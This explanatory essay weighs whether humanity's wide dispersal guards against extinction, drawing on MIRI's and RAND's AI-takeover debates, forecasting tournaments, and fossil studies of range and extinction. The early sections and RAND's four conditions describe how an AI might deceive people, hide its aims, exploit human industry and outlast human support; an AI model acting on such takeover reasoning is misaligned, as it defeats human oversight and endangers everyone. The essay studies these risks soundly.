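Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that slight concern for humans would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an answer on their book's website, they argue that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, and that its other preferences would distort any slight concern for them. It might keep edited humans, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. These outcomes would be terrible, but people survive in several of them. The answer is persuasive as an argument that the future would be bad, but weaker as an argument for extinction, which relies on their further expectation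 that an AI would probably never develop such concern at all.

Whoever is right about the AI's motives, dispersal doesn't affect whether humans survive. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that the number of horses has fallen by more than 80% since its peak around 1910. Horses lived all over the world, but that didn't prevent the decline. Those that survived were still useful or belonged to people who liked them.

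### The checkpoints objection

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, argue that people would have many chances to see such a danger coming. Species have wiped out others, they write, by competing for resources, hunting them or changing the environment. AI does none of these by itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. Before a superintelligence could treat humans as superfluous, someone would have to automate mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them. Each major step would be visible and give people a chance to intervene. Until the automation was complete, an intelligent system would recognise that it needs humans and try to preserve them.

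AI software has advanced enormously since 2023, but it still depends on people to build data centres and mine metals. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI wouldn't have to build an economy from nothing, because it could use human industry until it had built its own. That would shorten the period in which the AI depends on people, but it would still depend on them at first.

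MIRI's other reply is that people could notice a danger and still fail to stop it. A cautious company might halt its project while a careless one continues, and the more the economy relies on AI, the more it would cost to switch off. The warning might also be ambiguous. A fully automated mine would look the same whether or not it was a step towards catastrophe, and if it was profitable, its owners would have a strong incentive to believe it was harmless.

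An AI that needed miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them alive. That dependence would give it no reason to protect uncontacted peoples or islanders who contribute nothing to its supplies, yet these are the people whom dispersal is supposed to save. The benefit of the checkpoints is time to prevent a takeover.

Kraus thinks people would use that time. In the book's fictional story, an AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus calls such assumptions seriously implausible and expects visible disruption to alarm the public well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that alarm would help much, because humanity isn't good at responding to shocks.

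### Whether the argument assumes unlimited capability

The most common complaint about this view is that its adversary can do whatever the argument requires. A reader of the Observatory's post wrote that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools, and that critics of RAND should first name a strategy that would work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Kraus says more mildly that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security and monitoring could block many of the steps the book's AI takes easily.

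The complaint is reasonable. If an adversary is defined as able to overcome any obstacle, then dispersal and every other defence fail by definition, and we can't conclude anything from this about a system that someone might build.

MIRI imagines the adversary as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, which gives them about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would not speed up by the same factor, but expects such a nation to defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat a medieval one. Kraus accepts that the speed-up could be very large, but doubts it would make radically new technology easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

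The Observatory makes the same complaint about RAND's work. RAND examined three known dangers, so its researchers had to guess what something much smarter than they are would choose to do. Failing to think of a way to kill everyone is weak evidence that no way exists. But people are confident in Stockfish because it has played a vast number of games under fixed rules, and there is no comparable record of superintelligences fighting humanity. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

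The argument also depends on when an adversary would need the ability to reach every community on Earth. An AI trying to kill everyone at once would need it from the start, but one that had taken control and could keep it would have centuries to acquire it. Doubts about what the first superhuman systems could do are therefore much stronger reasons to doubt that they could take control than to doubt that an AI already in control could eventually kill everyone.

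## The view that protection depends on the kind of threat

Some researchers expect dispersal to protect well against some hazards but fail against others, so they examine each hazard separately. The most thorough attempt is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Although the report is about AI, it tests dispersal against nuclear war, disease and climate change, because the team asked how an AI might use each of them to kill everyone. Lathrop and Moon had worked on RAND's broader assessment of catastrophic risks (2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

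### How RAND tested the argument

According to Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The researchers did not estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction because they doubted that such forecasts, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, help policymakers much. They asked only whether an attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether an AI would want to make one, and they did not count the collapse of society as success.

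This is a hard test for the dispersal argument because it assumes that something is already trying to kill every human. It also avoids the long dispute about what goals an AI would have. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory rejected RAND's conclusion but agreed that RAND was right to study an AI's capabilities.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. In its view, some people would survive even if an AI somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. People are too scattered for the explosions to hit them all, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

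The researchers thought disease was a plausible extinction threat because an engineered pandemic could in principle be lethal enough and spread widely enough. But they thought communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would still have to kill the people in them.

They judged that ordinary climate change would not end the species, since people could move as far as the poles. A far more extreme change to the environment could make all of Earth uninhabitable, but someone would have to cause it deliberately and on an industrial scale.

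Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. This is weaker than the hypothesis the team started with. Dispersal was the main protection in the nuclear scenario, because so many places would escape the worst effects. In a pandemic, it would protect only people who could avoid contact with everyone else. It would offer no protection if every habitable place were lost, because the same cause would affect every population.

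### What an AI would need

The team also identified four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without humans to support it.

RAND concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen it scheme and deceive.

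Dispersal matters most to the fourth condition. RAND expected the initial catastrophe to leave survivors, so the AI would have to keep running after society had begun to collapse. By then, many of the people who ran its power supply and repaired its machines might be dead. The more scattered the survivors were, the longer the AI would have to run without those workers. This protection weakens as machines take over that work, even if the human population stays as large and widespread as it is now.

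The four necessary conditions on RAND's list may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 10% chance of being met. If they were independent, the chance of all four being met would be 1 in 10,000. If the last three always came together, because any AI clever enough for one was clever enough for the others, the chance would be 1 in 100. The same problem arises with regions that share a common cause, and RAND's list does not establish how closely the conditions are linked.

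The first condition is the most disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe requires neither hostility nor explicit intention to harm people. They list as possible causes AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, harmful use by humans, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that makes large changes to the environment because it is indifferent to whether humans survive. An AI therefore wouldn't need to form the aim of killing everyone itself, because a person could supply that aim or the AI's indifference could cause extinction without anyone intending it.

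This is a good objection to calling the first condition necessary, but it does less to undermine RAND's verdicts on the individual hazards. Nobody would set out to kill the survivors of an unintended catastrophe, so the catastrophe itself would have to kill everyone. Nuclear war probably wouldn't do that, whoever or whatever started it, but an indifferent AI that made the whole planet uninhabitable would.

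A study of three hazards also can't rule out a fourth, as the Observatory objected. This limits the reassuring findings, because even if nuclear war would leave survivors, another hazard might not. It doesn't affect the worrying findings, since discovering another hazard would not make disease any less dangerous.

### Four questions about any hazard

RAND's verdicts depend on a few features that are easy to look for in other hazards:

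- **Does the harm vary by place?** If it does, some populations may escape. If every region suffers equally, the number of regions hardly matters.
- **Does it need human contact to spread?** If so, people can protect themselves by staying apart. A loss of sunlight reaches everyone under the same sky, however isolated they are.
- **Does it persist?** Survivors can live on stored food through a bad year, but not through a bad century.
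- **Does it respond to survivors?** An adversary can return to a place that escaped the first time, whereas a volcano has no second plan.

The answers for four familiar hazards are as follows:

| Hazard | Harm varies by place? | Needs human contact? | Persists? | Responds to survivors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Yes, but loss of sunlight could be global | No | Years | No |
| Supervolcano | Yes, but cooling could be global | No | Years | No |
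| Nuclear war | Yes, both in the attacks and in the later famine | No | Years | The enemy does, the climate does not |
| Ordinary climate change | Yes | No | Centuries or more | No |

None of the four needs human contact, so isolation alone is no defence against them. Protection comes from people living in different climates with different food supplies. An uncontacted people in the Amazon has some of the best protection in the world against a pandemic, but its forest could still fail in a sudden global cold spell. Farmers in New Zealand are more exposed to a pandemic because they are in regular contact with the rest of the world, but they would be safer in a cold spell because they produce plenty of food in a mild climate surrounded by ocean. So the people most likely to survive one hazard may be poorly placed to survive another, and a count of remote communities is of little use until the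 hazard is known.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Ord thinks people might survive another impact of that size but that the risk of extinction would be high, while other researchers expect some populations to live through it. The main danger to people far from the impact would be the loss of sunlight, which could ruin harvests on every continent. Survivors would need stored food, or food that didn't depend on a normal growing season, until the sky cleared.

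Such an impact is extremely unlikely in any one century. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000. Smaller asteroids hit more often, and the risk researcher Seth Baum suggests treating any above 100 metres as a possible global catastrophe. Baum also stresses how uncertain it is whether an impact would bring down civilization, but that uncertainty is mostly about collapse rather than extinction. A 100-metre asteroid would leave most of the planet untouched.

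Supervolcanic eruptions are more common. Eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, occur once every 60,000 to 6 million years by one estimate, or between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century. Researchers once thought that Toba nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago, but more recent evidence suggests otherwise, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction. If they are right, Toba is a rare event that came close to a real test of dispersal, and humans survived it with a much smaller population and range than they have now.

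Flood basalts, immense outpourings of lava, are worse because they last much longer. They probably played a significant part in three of the five great mass extinctions, and each continued for hundreds of thousands of years. No stockpile would last that long, so people would have to find a permanent way to live in the changed world. Flood basalts occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

A hazard can therefore have a low extinction risk because it is survivable or because it is rare. Dispersal can only make a hazard more survivable, and the low figure for giant asteroids comes mostly from their rarity. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could strip away much of the ozone layer around the whole planet, so having people on every continent might help little. The extinction risk from these events is still low because they happen near Earth only once every 250 to 500 million years.

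Baum also warns about using humanity's long track record as a guide to natural hazards. Our ancestors faced eruptions without depending on a global economy, whereas many towns today rely on distant suppliers of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. A community that escaped all the direct effects of an eruption could still run short of food when trade stopped. The warning applies most strongly to cities, and much less to people who already grow or gather their own food.

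### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Many countries might not be hit at all in a nuclear war. The greater threat to them is nuclear winter, in which smoke from the fires could dim sunlight and cause harvests to fail for years. In a 2022 study that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, Xia and colleagues estimate that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. Most of the deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war.

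Other modellers dispute these figures. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. The estimates could differ by billions of deaths, but this matters much less for extinction, because even the more pessimistic ones leave billions of people alive.

Surviving a nuclear war would depend on latitude, food stocks and distance from the fighting. The most likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, and oceans soften sudden cooling, so researchers who rank islands as refuges tend to favour Australia and New Zealand. Because the resulting famine would be so uneven, nuclear war is probably the best example of a catastrophe in which dispersal would protect the species without helping most people.

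That protection partly reflects the size of the world's nuclear arsenals, which held more than 70,000 warheads at their peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. RAND assessed the current stockpile, so its conclusion would need checking again if countries built many more weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but adds that it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with any other threat. Even if many people survived, they might have lost most of the laboratories, governments and transport that help people respond to danger. The dispersal argument doesn't account for this loss because it considers only the number of survivors.

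### Climate change

Climate change differs from the sudden hazards because it is slow and very uneven, though it is already happening and will last for centuries. As some regions become too hot or dry to support many people, others become milder. Vermeer expects people to find new places to live even in a much warmer world. For the species to survive, only some of them need to succeed, but those who couldn't move would suffer terribly, and borders might stop far more people than distance would.

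How hot the planet gets depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity. Warming beyond that is harder to rule out. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels broke up a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight, adding about 8°C to the warming that had already occurred. Its developers stressed how uncertain this result was.

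Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that warming could make other global threats worse. These positions are closer than they sound, because a lack of research is a reason to be less confident in the low estimate but doesn't show how climate change could kill everyone. Similarly, ÓhÉigeartaigh finds substantial global harm from the loss of species and ecosystems, but no direct path to human extinction.

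A commission of the medical journal The Lancet came to a similar view in October 2026. It assessed 17 threats to health and rated two as having "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 included climate change, natural pandemics and obesity, as Dockrill (2026) reported in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. Obesity had the largest avoidable burden of the 15, equal to about 46 COVID-19 pandemics by the commission's measure of healthy years lost, which shows that a threat can do great harm without coming close to causing extinction.

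The commission's deadline matters for a slow hazard. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), a commentary on the commission's report, describes climate breakdown as a real extinction risk in later centuries. People would have longer to adapt, but the warming would also have longer to build up. Dispersal would fail only if the heat made the coolest inhabited places unliveable as well as the hottest.

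### What forecasters assumed about survivors

Forecasts that give separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction can show how much protection people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

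As the institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the second number by the first gives a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to go all the way: about one time in three for the experts and one in nine for the superforecasters. The tournament's results for individual hazards are more revealing:

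| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | about 1 in 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
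| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

Both groups thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe than engineered disease was, and both expected it to leave survivors in the great majority of cases. That matches RAND's conclusion. Both also thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Even the superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, assumed that a large, widespread population would give less protection if it did.

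The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about engineered disease. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe at about four times the superforecasters' estimate, and the probability of extinction at a hundred times. So they disagreed much more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe than about whether one would happen. RAND was also uncertain about survival, because its conclusion on disease depended on communities that isolate themselves.

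These ratios are only a rough guide. The median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people, and nobody has a track record of telling a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% one. The gap between the two forecasts also reflects more than dispersal. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would count as a catastrophe, and the other 85% might survive because the disease was mild, they had a vaccine or they lived far away.

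The organisers hoped that discussion and cash prizes would bring the two groups to agreement, but *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they failed to converge in most categories. Informed people argued for months without settling how much protection humanity has, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about it.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, yet the Lancet commission was still relying on them in 2026 when it cited extinction risks from AI of 0.4% and 3%. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, contrasts them with the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, over three times the experts' figure for the rest of the century. Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate. It also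 combines the chance of an AI catastrophe with the chance that nobody survives it, so we can't tell from it whether Hubinger expects dispersal to fail more often than the forecasters did or just thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

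## Does a wide range protect species from extinction?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, but many other species have died out, and biologists have compared them with those that survived. If a wide range and large numbers generally protect species, that is some evidence for the dispersal argument. The comparisons also help identify when that protection fails.

### Species alive today

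*Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 31,865 species of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians. It separated species that live only on islands smaller than Australia from those that live on continents or on both continents and islands.

| Where the species live | Species | Extinct since 1500 | Now threatened |
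|---|---|---|---|
| Only on islands | 7,569 | 236 (3.12%) | 34.0% |
| On a continent, or on both | 24,296 | 72 (0.30%) | 19.3% |

Island species have died out about ten times as often as other species, but they differ in more than the size of their range. Animals that evolved without rats or cats often have no defence against them, and the study links past island extinctions mainly to invasive species and overexploitation, such as hunting. The tenfold gap therefore probably overstates the effect of range size alone.

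Zhang and colleagues included body size, habitat, climate and human pressure in their statistical models to separate the influence of range from these other factors. Among island species, a smaller range was associated with a higher extinction risk in all four classes of animal.

This result could be circular, because the risk scores come from the IUCN Red List, which treats a small range as one reason to call a species threatened. Criterion B covers species with small ranges, and criterion D2 covers those that occupy less than 20 square kilometres or live in five or fewer locations.

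Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every model twice, the second time without the 5,794 species that IUCN had listed as threatened under either criterion. The effect of range remained. This is a demanding test, because removing many threatened species with small ranges while keeping the unthreatened ones should weaken the link between small range and threat. They say only that it reduces the circularity to some extent. The objection applies less to the extinction counts in the table, since IUCN doesn't declare a species extinct because its range was small.

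Amphibians are an exception to the island pattern, because those on islands are at no greater risk than the rest. The study's main explanation is that their worst dangers, including a chytrid fungus, pollution and climate change, affect islands and continents alike. The most vulnerable amphibians may also have died out earlier in both places, or poor survey data may hide a difference. Despite the dangers they share with continental species, island amphibians with smaller ranges were still at higher risk than those with larger ones.

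Davidson, Shoemaker and colleagues estimated how large a mammal species' range must be for its extinction risk to be low in *Geography of current and future global mammal extinction risk* (2017). They used the traits and surroundings of 4,864 species to predict which ones the Red List would class as at risk, and range size was the best predictor. Species with ranges larger than about 7.7 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Australia, were at low risk. Risk rose quickly below that size, especially below about 1 million square kilometres, the area of Egypt. The North American deer mouse has a range well above 7.7 million square kilometres, while the endangered hairy-nosed otter of Southeast Asia has a range just under 1 million.

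Humans live across an area more than ten times the upper figure. These thresholds are less independent than the results for island species, because Davidson and colleagues kept species in their analysis that IUCN had listed for having small ranges. They acknowledge this circularity and say they were not trying to rank the true causes of extinction.

Some of the same findings suggest a higher risk for humans. Risk was higher for mammals above 8.6 kilograms, and primates were among the orders most at risk. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 97% of primates confined to islands were threatened. But large mammals and other primates are in trouble mainly because people hunt them and clear forests. No other species currently dominates the world and endangers humans in the same way.

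### Ordinary times in the fossil record

The extinctions in Zhang and colleagues' study span about five centuries, and people caused many of them. The fossil record spans hundreds of millions of years and includes catastrophes far larger than any in human history. It is best for hard-shelled animals that lived on the sea floor. Palaeontologists often count genera, which are groups of closely related species, because many fossils can't be identified to the species level.

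Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, examined the fossil record of sea-floor invertebrates over about 500 million years. For the great majority of that time, widespread genera were significantly more likely to survive than those with narrow ranges. This remained true after they controlled for each genus's abundance and number of species.

Jablonski's *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity* reports that mollusc genera with many widespread species lasted a median of 130 million years, compared with 32 million for those with a few localised species. Part of that gap may come from the number of species, since a genus survives as long as any one of its species does.

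In *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026) followed 1,215 marine genera through the last 23 million years. Genera that lost more of their range were more likely to die out, but among genera with ranges of the same size, earlier losses made little difference. The model that predicted extinction best still used both range size and earlier losses. If something similar holds for humans, the amount of habitable territory left after a catastrophe matters more than the amount lost. The comparison is loose because Straube and colleagues measured changes over millions of years.

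The reason widespread genera last longer is less clear. One explanation is that distant populations recolonise places where a genus has died out. Another is that genera which happen to last a long time have more time to spread. Heim and Peters (2011), in *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera*, pointed out that the two explanations make different predictions. If only time matters, a widespread genus should be as likely to disappear from a given region as a genus that lives nowhere else. If distant populations protect it, the widespread genus should last longer there.

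One study found that genera which occupied a greater variety of environments within a region tended to have wider ranges and to last longer. This suggests that a wide range is partly a sign of tolerance for different conditions. An animal that can live in many conditions will spread further, and it may also survive a change that kills a more specialised one. Range and tolerance are therefore hard to separate, but having populations far apart helps when a disaster is local, whereas tolerance can help even when there is nowhere to escape to.

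### Mass extinctions

Palaeontologists usually recognise five major mass extinctions, relatively short periods in which an unusually large share of animal life died out. Payne and Finnegan found that range made less difference to survival in these periods, and in several smaller crises, than in ordinary times.

Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, measured the change in 6,562 genera from five classes of sea-floor animals. They defined a genus's range as the greatest distance between its known fossils from the same period. Their statistical method came from ecologists who catch, mark and release wild animals, and it allows for genera that were alive in a period but left no fossils that anyone has found. In simplified form, the model is

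ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + bR

Here q is the probability that a genus dies out, R is its range in standard deviations from the average, a is the general level of danger, and b is the effect of range. If b is negative, a wide range protects a genus from extinction.

A mass extinction can both raise the average risk of extinction and weaken the protection a wide range gives, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in ordinary times a genus with an average range has a 5% chance of dying out and b is −1. A range one standard deviation wider reduces that chance to 1.9%. If a catastrophe raises the chance for a genus with an average range to 60% and changes b to −0.1, the same extra range reduces it only to 58%.

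In the real data, a narrow range was strongly associated with extinction in all five classes during ordinary times. During mass extinctions, the association was weaker for bivalves (such as clams and mussels) and gastropods (snails and their relatives), and too weak to distinguish from no association for trilobites and two classes of brachiopods.

Range may still have protected those three classes during mass extinctions. Monarrez and colleagues had data on 81 ordinary intervals but only five mass extinctions, so their estimates for the mass extinctions are much less certain. For both classes of brachiopods, the best-supported model used the same rule for mass extinctions as for ordinary intervals. There is good evidence that range protects less in a mass extinction, but weaker evidence that it gives no protection.

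Dunhill and Wills (2015), in *Geographic range did not confer resilience to extinction in terrestrial vertebrates*, studied fossils of land vertebrates from the Triassic and Jurassic periods. During most of that time, groups of animals tended to gain diversity as their range expanded and lose it as their range shrank. This pattern disappeared in the mass extinction at the end of the Triassic, about 201 million years ago, which coincided with enormous volcanic eruptions.

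Just before the end-Triassic extinction, phytosaurs, a group of crocodile-like reptiles, had a similar range to theropods, the group of dinosaurs that later included *Tyrannosaurus*. The phytosaurs died out, while the theropods kept their diversity and went on to spread further. Range can't explain why only the theropods survived.

This study has two weaknesses as evidence about protection. Losing species usually makes a group lose territory too, so the pattern in ordinary times doesn't show that range came first. The study also divided time into intervals of 2 million to 19 million years, while the extinction took less than a million years. Dunhill and Wills argue that such long intervals should have blurred any sudden change, and that it is therefore more remarkable that they could see one.

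### The disagreement about the end of the Cretaceous

Jablonski found that a wide range still protected bivalves in the mass extinction that followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Jablonski divided the world's seas into 16 provinces and counted how many each of 289 genera occupied. About 70% of the genera found in only one or two provinces died out, compared with 20% of those found in eight or more. Range predicted survival better than body size or the number of species in a genus.

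Foster, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *How predictable are mass extinction events?*, reached a different result for the same catastrophe. They used machine learning to predict extinction from nine traits of marine genera, including range, measured by the number of tectonic plates a genus lived on. In most periods, range and the number of species in a genus were the best predictors. At the end of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous, neither had a strong influence, and other traits were more useful, such as what an animal's shell was made of and whether it lived above or below the sea floor.

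The two results may be compatible. Jablonski compared bivalves with other bivalves, while Foster and colleagues combined animals as different as bivalves, corals and cephalopods. Range could affect which bivalves survived even if the differences between bivalves and cephalopods mattered more overall. Monarrez and colleagues support this reading, because they also found that range continued to protect bivalves in mass extinctions, and the result barely changed when they left out the end-Cretaceous extinction.

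Jablonski notes that the most widespread bivalve genera suffer almost no extinction in ordinary times, yet a fifth of them disappeared in this catastrophe. The range of the genus predicted survival, but the ranges of its individual species and local abundance did not. A genus can be widespread because it contains one widespread species or because many local species live in different places, and it survives if any of them does. Humans are the only living species of *Homo*, so the genus would end if they died out.

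### Why range protects less in a global disaster

The usual explanation is that mass extinctions change conditions everywhere at once. Payne and Finnegan suggest that a widespread disturbance can kill genera with similar bodies and ways of life all over the world. Populations elsewhere can't recolonise a lost region if the same change has killed them too.

There is also a selection effect. Palaeontologists identify mass extinctions by how many groups died out, and a disaster that left half the world unharmed would rarely wipe out enough groups to count. Foster and colleagues similarly suggest that these events were so severe because the disturbance was so widespread. Many regional disasters must have killed enormous numbers of animals without wiping out widespread genera, and they don't appear on the list of mass extinctions. The fossil record therefore doesn't imply that a wide range is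 useless in most large disasters.

Physical tolerance seems to matter more when there is nowhere to escape to, but which traits help depends on what the disaster does. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, that the extinction at the end of the Permian was worst for heavily shelled animals with simple breathing and circulation, which would have coped badly with warmer, more acidic water that held less oxygen. At the end of the Cretaceous, by contrast, animals thought to be more sensitive to acidic water survived better than others.

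Even a global disaster can strike places unequally, as the dispersal argument assumes. The same review reports that sea urchins suffered more extinctions near the asteroid's impact site than farther away. How much a wide range protects a species depends on whether the least affected places remain habitable.

### Whether large numbers help

The evidence that abundance protects species is weaker than the evidence that a wide range does. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* (Trubovitz, Renaudie and colleagues, 2023) studied radiolarians, single-celled plankton with glassy skeletons. It compared how common each species was with how long it lasted, using 189 species from the Southern Ocean and 101 from the tropical Pacific. The most common species were thousands of times more abundant than the rarest, but abundance explained less than a tenth of the variation in how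 long species lasted.

Plankton are an unusual test because even a rare species can have a huge population. Chance deaths may threaten a species with 500 members but not one with many billions, so further population growth might make no difference. Earlier studies of larger marine animals gave mixed results. Some found that abundant groups lasted longer, while another found that range was the better predictor. Trubovitz and colleagues conclude from earlier work that high abundance doesn't seem to help in mass extinctions.

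Rarity doesn't always mean that a species is in danger. *Survival, rarity, and extinction in tropical stony corals* notes that some species have always been rare and may be adapted to it. A species that has only recently become rare may lack the traits it needs to survive in small numbers. A human population of 8 million might be almost as safe from bad luck as one of 8 billion, but humans are used to living in billions and could have trouble if they were suddenly reduced to thousands.

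### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon of North America was possibly the world's most abundant bird two centuries ago, with a population of about 4 billion, but the last one died in 1914.

The collapse seems to have had two stages, according to *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a medical paper that uses the pigeon as a comparison. First, people cut down the hardwood forests and killed the birds in enormous numbers. Commercial hunters followed the nesting flocks, and railways carried the meat to distant cities. This left scattered, smaller flocks with little contact between them.

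In the second stage, the decline continued because passenger pigeons relied on huge flocks to protect them from predators and to find food and breeding sites. Smaller flocks lost a larger share of their birds to predators and were worse at finding food, so they shrank further. Biologists call this an Allee effect, in which each member of a sparse population becomes less likely to survive and reproduce as numbers fall.

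Counting survivors doesn't show whether they live in large enough groups to survive. If 99.9% of the pigeons had died, 4 million would still have been alive, but every flock could have died out if each was too small to feed and protect itself.

Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed. The medical paper argues that hunting and habitat loss can't explain the final disappearance by themselves. That is hard to establish, because people kept killing the birds as the flocks shrank, which might have been enough to wipe them out. The population may also have been naturally unstable. *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds* describes very large swings in the pigeon's numbers, and if hunting intensified during a natural decline, the earlier billions would have made the species look safer than it was. Hung and colleagues also inferred large swings from the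 DNA of museum specimens, but Murray and colleagues later analyzed more DNA and concluded that instability did not contribute to the extinction.

These explanations have different implications for whether a large population protects a species. If hunters killed the pigeons until none were left, the large population failed to protect them because the hunting never stopped. If the birds needed large flocks to survive, the species could have been doomed while millions were still alive, even if all hunting had stopped.

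The hunters wanted meat and money. Like the people who clear orangutans' forests, they did not want to drive the pigeons extinct, and they would have been better off with a permanent supply of them.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

In the 19th century, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts destroyed crops and pasture from central Canada to Texas. The damage between 1874 and 1877 was so severe that Congress created the United States Entomological Commission to study and control the insects, according to *Control of Pest Grasshoppers in North America*. Yet the species disappeared within about 30 years. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution*, a genetic study of a living locust species, still calls the disappearance inexplicable.

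In the best-known explanation, the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argued that the locust depended on a much smaller area than its range suggested. Swarms covered a vast area in outbreak years, but between outbreaks the species retreated to river valleys in the northern Rocky Mountains, where it could breed permanently. Settlers moved into the same valleys, ploughed and irrigated the soil where the locusts laid their eggs, and brought in cattle. In Lockwood's account, a fairly small number of farmers unknowingly destroyed one of the continent's most abundant animals.

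A living species, the red locust, makes it more plausible that a widespread species can depend on a few small areas. Its last great plague, from 1927 to 1944, reached most of Africa south of the equator. But its recognised outbreak areas are eight relatively small, seasonally flooded grasslands, according to *Invasions and Local Outbreaks of Four Species of Plague Locusts*. A map of the plague would not show how much the species depends on those areas.

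Other researchers have blamed changes in climate, the disappearance of the bison, or new crops such as alfalfa. Some doubted that the locust was extinct and suspected that it was a swarming form of a grasshopper that is still common, but DNA from museum specimens suggests that it was a separate species. Lockwood's explanation fits the speed of the collapse and the lack of any deliberate campaign that could have caused it, but nobody was watching the valleys closely enough at the time to confirm it.

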